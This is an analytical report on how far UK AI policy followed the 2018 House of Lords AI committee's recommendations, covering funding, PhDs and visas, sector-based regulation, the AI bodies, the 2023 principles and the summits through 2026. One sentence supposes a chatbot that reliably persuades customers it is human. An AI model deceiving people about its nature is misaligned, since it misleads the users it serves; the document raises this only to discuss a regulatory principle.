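| The deal itself | £603 million | £342 million |

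The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) and its updated web version, *AI Sector Deal*, give the same figures, so paragraph 53 appears to be wrong. The £603 million also includes contributions from industry and universities. When the government announced the deal, it said that newly allocated public funding was more than £300 million, about a third of the headline total. The trade publication UKAuthority, in *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence*, noted that the deal repeated several measures ministers had already announced.

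### The warning about deep learning

The committee thought deep learning was drawing attention away from other research. The method needs large amounts of data and computing power, and there were signs that the price of processing power was falling more slowly. AI systems were also poor at transfer learning, or using knowledge from one task in another. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought progress could plateau after "all the low hanging fruit has been picked". The committee wanted the government and universities to support a wider range of AI research so that Britain would not miss the next advance.

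Deep learning did not plateau, and the leading AI models of 2026 are deep neural networks trained with far more data and computing power. They can write software and prove theorems. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in June 2017, the month the House appointed the committee. Some witnesses had been more optimistic and pointed to specialised AI chips, which later became essential to training larger models.

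The committee's historical argument has lasted better. The American researcher Marvin Minsky had called neural networks "sterile", and many in the field agreed for decades. Geoffrey Hinton renewed interest in them while most researchers were investing in expert systems, which are programs built on written rules and have since largely disappeared. A country that funded only the methods then in fashion would have missed deep learning. This is a good reason to keep funding some unfashionable research, whatever happens to deep learning.

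The UK government responded to the warning, and to a request to replace any European research funding that Britain lost after Brexit, with a single paragraph about the Sector Deal that addressed neither. Britain did not join the European Union's next research programme, Horizon Europe, until January 2024, although the government guaranteed funding for successful British applicants in the meantime.

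### PhDs, courses and visas

Almost every AI developer that gave evidence to the committee said people with advanced training in machine learning were scarce and expensive. Companies were also hiring the academics who would have trained more. Following the Hall-Pesenti Review, the government had promised 200 extra PhD places a year. Pesenti admitted that the review's numbers had come down in discussions with civil servants. He suggested thinking in terms of "tens of thousands" of places within a decade, but said universities first needed enough staff to teach the students.

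The committee did not adopt his figure, but it asked for more places and several other changes.

| Committee's request | Government's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| More PhD places, with companies paying half the cost | Cited student loans and 450 planned places, but did not address the split | Up to £100 million for 1,000 PhDs over five years |
| Conversion courses lasting three to six months | Named conversion courses among areas where governments "may act" | Up to 2,500 places on longer courses |
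| More women and ethnic minority students on publicly funded PhDs | Made a general promise to recruit a diverse workforce | Up to 1,000 scholarships for conversion courses |
| Machine learning skills on the Tier 2 visa shortage list | Restated an earlier increase in Tier 1 visas | Programming jobs added to the list in 2019 |

The 1,000 PhDs work out at 200 a year, the number the government had promised before the committee reported. In the UK government's Sector Deal, companies pledged an estimated £60 million alongside £100 million of public money, so their share was a little over a third rather than half. The government funded 12 more doctoral training centres in 2023, but its programmes have remained far short of what Pesenti suggested.

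Conversion courses came closer to what the committee wanted, and the UK government counted them among the achievements of the Sector Deal. But they were master's courses, which usually take a year of full-time study and are harder to combine with a job than a course of three to six months. The scholarships were for under-represented groups, including women and black and disabled students. The campaign group Liberty told the committee that women made up only 17% of people working in technology, and the committee thought more diverse teams would be better at spotting bias in their data. The committee had wanted to widen access to PhDs in particular, so the scholarships met its request only indirectly.

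More recent policy has focused on the general workforce. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* reports that people have completed more than 1.7 million courses under its AI Skills Boost programme. These short courses may help employees use AI, but they will not do much to help companies that need researchers.

The committee also asked for clearer guidance on the apprenticeship levy, a tax on large employers that pays for training. Paul Clarke of Ocado complained that the levy had "carved a hole" in his company's training budget. The UK government agreed to make the guidance clear and noted that companies could transfer up to 10% of their levy funds to other employers, including start-ups.

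In their answer on visas, ministers cited their doubling of Tier 1 visas for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year, which the committee had already judged insufficient. The committee welcomed the increase but said that companies also needed people who could put research into practice without being leaders in their field. It suggested adding machine learning to the Tier 2 shortage list, which let employers recruit from outside Europe without first advertising the job within Europe. In 2015, 7% of the digital technology workforce came from outside the European Union and 6% from other EU countries.

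Ministers did not mention the shortage list in their reply, but in October 2019 they added all programming and software development jobs to it. In February 2020 they replaced the exceptional talent visa with a Global Talent visa that has no annual limit.

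## How far did later UK AI policy follow the report?

UK policy on AI regulation has stayed close to the report's advice. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence advised against a general AI law, and Britain still had none in December 2026. But ministers already held the same view when the committee reported, so the agreement is weak evidence of its influence.

### The case against a general AI law

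The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sorted its witnesses on regulation into three camps, one of which thought existing law was sufficient. The Law Society saw no obvious reason for new legislation and advised waiting until any gaps became clear. Bradley Love, a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out that Britain already had laws on faulty products and on harmful code such as viruses. Joseph Reger of the technology company Fujitsu went further and said that AI needed no regulation "because it is a competitive race".

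A second group wanted immediate action. The academics Sarah Morley and David Lawrence saw an urgent need for rules on companies that create AI. The law firm Bristows thought regulation could help the industry, just as strict aviation rules have helped people trust a risky activity. The third group, which included Baker McKenzie, preferred to act in stages.

Witnesses also disagreed about who should enforce any rules. The research body ORBIT and the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted a new AI regulator or supervisory body. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group feared that a new body would overlap with many existing regulators, and preferred teaching those regulators about AI.

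The committee found several arguments against an AI law persuasive. Jerry Fishenden, a digital government expert, warned that companies might stop calling their products AI to escape the rules. This objection is weak, because a law can define AI by what it does. Chris Reed, a law professor, objected more convincingly that it was impossible to write one set of rules for every AI system. A film recommender and a tool for diagnosing cancer, for example, have little in common.

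The committee rejected "blanket AI-specific regulation" for the time being. In its summary, it said existing regulators were best placed to regulate AI in their own sectors. In its numbered conclusion, it more cautiously said they were best placed to consider the impact of any regulation that might later be needed. It asked the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in the law.

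The committee also worried that regulators could not afford the extra work. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said that with new data protection law arriving, her office's position was like "changing a tyre on a moving car". The committee wanted the government to ask the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, whether regulators had enough money.

The UK government replied that it "agrees with the recommendation" on regulation, one of its plainest answers to the committee. Agreeing required no change of position, because it had already told the committee in written evidence that sector regulators should help to adapt the rules. On resources, it did not mention the National Audit Office, but cited £9 million for the centre and a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which it had announced before the committee reported. The fund was meant to help regulators bring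 new products to market, not to pay for investigations.

### Parliament's follow-ups

The Lords debated the committee's work on 19 November 2018. Lord Clement-Jones gave the government "a mixed scorecard", according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament. He welcomed the government's support for data portability and the centre's first two studies, on bias and on microtargeting. He thought the education department had been defensive about skills, and called the AI Sector Deal only a start towards the national policy framework the committee wanted. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, saw "very few examples of actions". The minister, Lord Henley, gave the government's response five or six out of ten, perhaps a little more. He compared premature regulation to making a man with a red flag walk in front of every motor car.

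The Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords committees, followed up with written questions in January 2020. In her reply that August, the science minister Solloway (2020) said that a ministerial group on future regulation had met in October 2018 and February 2019. The group's work had led to a white paper on regulating new technologies in general. Solloway did not name any areas of regulation that the group thought needed to change, although the Committee had asked her to.

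The Liaison Committee then heard nine witnesses and published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* in December 2020. The report praised the government for setting up advisory bodies but wanted better coordination, starting "at the top", according to UK Parliament. It repeated the 2018 advice on regulation, concluding that cross-cutting rules could not currently deal with the challenges of AI, despite concerns about gaps in the law on social media and facial recognition. The law firm CMS said it was not entirely clear what evidence supported this conclusion.

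Ministers replied in February 2021, in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Liaison Committee's request | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee to direct AI policy | Described how departments shared responsibility, and said a future strategy would consider the question |
| A five-year AI strategy | Was considering a similar proposal from the AI Council |
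| National standards for ethical AI | Would consider them when deciding the centre's future role |
| A training course for regulators by July 2021 | Regulators would discuss their needs, which "may result" in a course |
| A government Chief Data Officer | Named three new heads of digital and data bodies |

The reply on training is good evidence of modest influence. A working group of 32 regulators and other organisations was to form a sub-group to take the Liaison Committee's recommendations forward. According to UK Parliament, Simon McDougall of the Information Commissioner's Office called the original report "ground-breaking" in evidence to the follow-up inquiry. That suggests regulators valued it, but he did not name a decision it had changed.

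The government published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. The Lords had asked for a five-year strategy. The AI Council, which advised the government, had also proposed a strategy in its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, which drew on the views of more than 100 other experts. Ministers cited the council's proposal when they answered the Lords, so the council probably had more effect.

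By the next debate, on 25 May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones had changed his mind about regulation. In 2018 he had told the House that existing regulators should ensure ethical behaviour. Now he thought "some horizontality" was needed, meaning some requirements that apply across government, business and society (Hansard, 2022). He wanted regulation to include standards for assessing the impact of AI systems, auditing them and monitoring them in use. His two main reasons were that the European Union's planned AI Act would apply to British companies doing business there, and that police and schools were already using facial recognition and other biometric technology. He did not ask for a single AI regulator. He later introduced a bill on automated decisions by public authorities. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes cites this bill in support of wider legislation.

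### What became of the AI bodies

The committee had relied on three new bodies to coordinate policy. The Office for AI was working by June 2018, when it contributed to the government's response, but the other two took longer. Ministers did not announce the AI Council's members until May 2019, and the council first met formally that September. When Solloway wrote to the Lords in August 2020, she reported only one formal meeting and one informal one. She also thought it was too early to assess the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee had wanted quarterly agreements on work programmes, but Solloway instead described shared board members and "regular check-ins" between the centre and the Turing Institute.

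The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) says it grew from three staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021. Its budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019–20 to £4.5 million in 2021–22, and it published 12 reports, including major reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms. But ministers never gave it the legal independence they had originally intended, and the Lords were still asking for this in 2022.

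None of the three bodies survives in its original form. Ministers wound up the AI Council in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created that February, absorbed the Office for AI. In February 2024 the department renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The committee had wanted bodies that the public could recognise and turn to for advice, but a unit inside a department is harder to find and less free to criticise ministers.

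In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most powerful AI models. This was more than 20 times the centre's budget for 2021–22, though the sum was not for a single year. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The committee had not proposed a body like this.

### The principles of 2018 and 2023

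The white paper that ministers promised in the 2022 debate appeared in March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles for regulators to interpret and apply in their own fields, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024) explains. The committee had also listed five principles, but the two lists only partly overlap.

| Committee's principle, 2018 | Closest principle in the white paper, 2023 | Main change |
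|---|---|---|
| Common good and benefit of humanity | None | Dropped |
| Intelligibility and fairness | Appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness | Split in two, with "appropriate" added |
| Data rights and privacy | None of its own | Left mainly to data protection law |
| Education to flourish alongside AI | None | Left to skills policy |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Safety, security and robustness | A ban became a standard for managing risk |
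| None | Accountability and governance | New as a principle |
| None | Contestability and redress | New as a principle |

Some of the changes made the list more useful to a regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, cannot enforce a principle that AI should benefit humanity, but it can ask who in a bank is responsible for a lending model and how a rejected customer can appeal. The committee had raised accountability and complaints in 2018 but had not included them in its list of principles. It wanted the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to set out clear principles for accountability, and people to know where to complain about AI.

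The loss of the fifth principle matters more. A chatbot that reliably persuades customers it is human could be safe, secure and robust, yet the committee's wording would arguably forbid it. Regulators could still object on transparency grounds, but they would have to decide how much transparency was "appropriate".

The white paper's principles more probably came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019 its members, including the UK, agreed principles covering fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness, security and safety, and accountability. They also provide for people to challenge decisions that harm them. Ministers wrote in the white paper that its principles built on the OECD's. Even Lord Clement-Jones, in the 2022 debate, asked for rules to embed the OECD principles rather than his committee's.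 The committee published its principles a year before the OECD did, but companies such as IBM and Sage had adopted similar ideas even earlier.

Ministers followed the order the committee had suggested for its AI code, with voluntary principles first and legislation later if necessary. The white paper's principles had no legal force of their own. The government expected eventually to give regulators a duty to have due regard to them, but has not done so. It also did not adopt the committee's idea of a seal of approval for companies, since the principles were addressed to regulators.

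### From a London summit to Bletchley Park

The committee had also asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. It wanted governments, large and small companies, academics and civil society to take part "on as equal a footing as possible" in developing a common framework for ethical AI. The government's 2018 response reprinted this request but did not answer it. When the Liaison Committee asked again in 2020, Solloway pointed to London Tech Week, an annual series of technology events, and noted that the UK had signed up to the OECD and G20 principles. Those principles met part of the summit's purpose, but Britain had not convened the talks.

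Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, but this summit had a narrower purpose than the one the report had recommended holding. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted governments to agree on the risks of "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models) and on how to reduce those risks together. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several governments and leading companies also agreed to work together on testing new models.

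The declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but the summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control. The committee had also taken misuse seriously, and wanted researchers applying for grants to explain how they would prevent it. But it had played down superintelligent machines, which are central to fears about losing control of AI. The guest list also differed from what the committee had in mind. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

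Ministers had shown no interest in the committee's proposal in 2018 or 2020, so it is unlikely to have led to the Bletchley Park summit. More likely causes were the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a public warning from leading researchers and executives in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Sunak announced the summit the following month.

### Regulation since the white paper

Much of the criticism since 2023 has concerned how well regulators can do the work that the Lords committee wanted to leave to them. In 2024 the government offered £10 million to help them respond to AI, the same sum as the Pioneer Fund of 2018. A Commons committee called this "clearly insufficient" compared with even the UK revenues of the leading AI developers, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Its report, *Governance of AI*, found that regulators had begun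 to apply the five principles in their sectors. The MPs wanted the next government to be ready to legislate and to set criteria for doing so, according to the law firm Wiggin.

Regulators' limited powers are a problem, as well as their funding. Regulators told another parliamentary committee that they could act only on how people deploy and use AI, according to Computer Weekly. Neither Ofcom, the communications regulator, nor the Information Commissioner's Office could refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. These limits make it harder to regulate general-purpose models, which the 2018 committee did not have to consider. Financial regulators oversee a bank's lending software, but one general-purpose model may help to write a bank's letters, a doctor's notes and a pupil's homework, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

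Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. But since winning the election, its ministers have continued to defend the approach they inherited. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems because "they are the experts", according to UK Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* records that in November a minister also cited a proposed AI growth lab, where regulators from all sectors could work together. In January 2026 Lord Leong described a system in which regulators apply shared principles such as safety, fairness and transparency, according to UK Parliament.

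This is close to what the committee advised in 2018, with common principles added. Other parliamentary committees have also supported parts of the sector-based approach. A Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, concluded that extensive legislation aimed only at them was premature because "the technology is too new", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But it also criticised slow progress in carrying out the white paper. The Commons Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of doing too little about AI but did not ask for a special regime, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

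Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the committee in 2018, became one of the main opponents of that approach. In March 2024 the Lords held the second reading, the first full debate, of his bill to create an AI authority. He said the authority would assess whether all existing regulators could handle AI, and would not be a "huge, cumbersome regulator" itself (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The committee had given similar work to the Office for AI and the centre, so his bill would have put part of the committee's plan into law. The bill fell at the general election that year, and he reintroduced it in 2025.

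His language has since become stronger. Holmes (2026) wrote in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach "can no longer be accepted". In a Lords debate that June, he asked ministers about the case for a cross-sector bill (Hansard, 2026). Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, replied that existing regulators should apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator.

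The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the government's latest position on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This proposal is closer than Bletchley Park was to the common framework the committee wanted, although the committee had hoped for a broader gathering than the G20 governments that would negotiate it. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, almost six years after the Liaison Committee asked for one. The timing suggests that he was responding to recent advances in AI rather than to earlier recommendations.

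*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. The 2018 Lords committee had also wanted international rules without a general AI law at home, but mainly because it thought legislation was premature. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI makes waiting for other countries harder to justify. Britain could meanwhile pass a narrow law on the most powerful models, as Labour promised in 2024, and adjust it once there is an international agreement.
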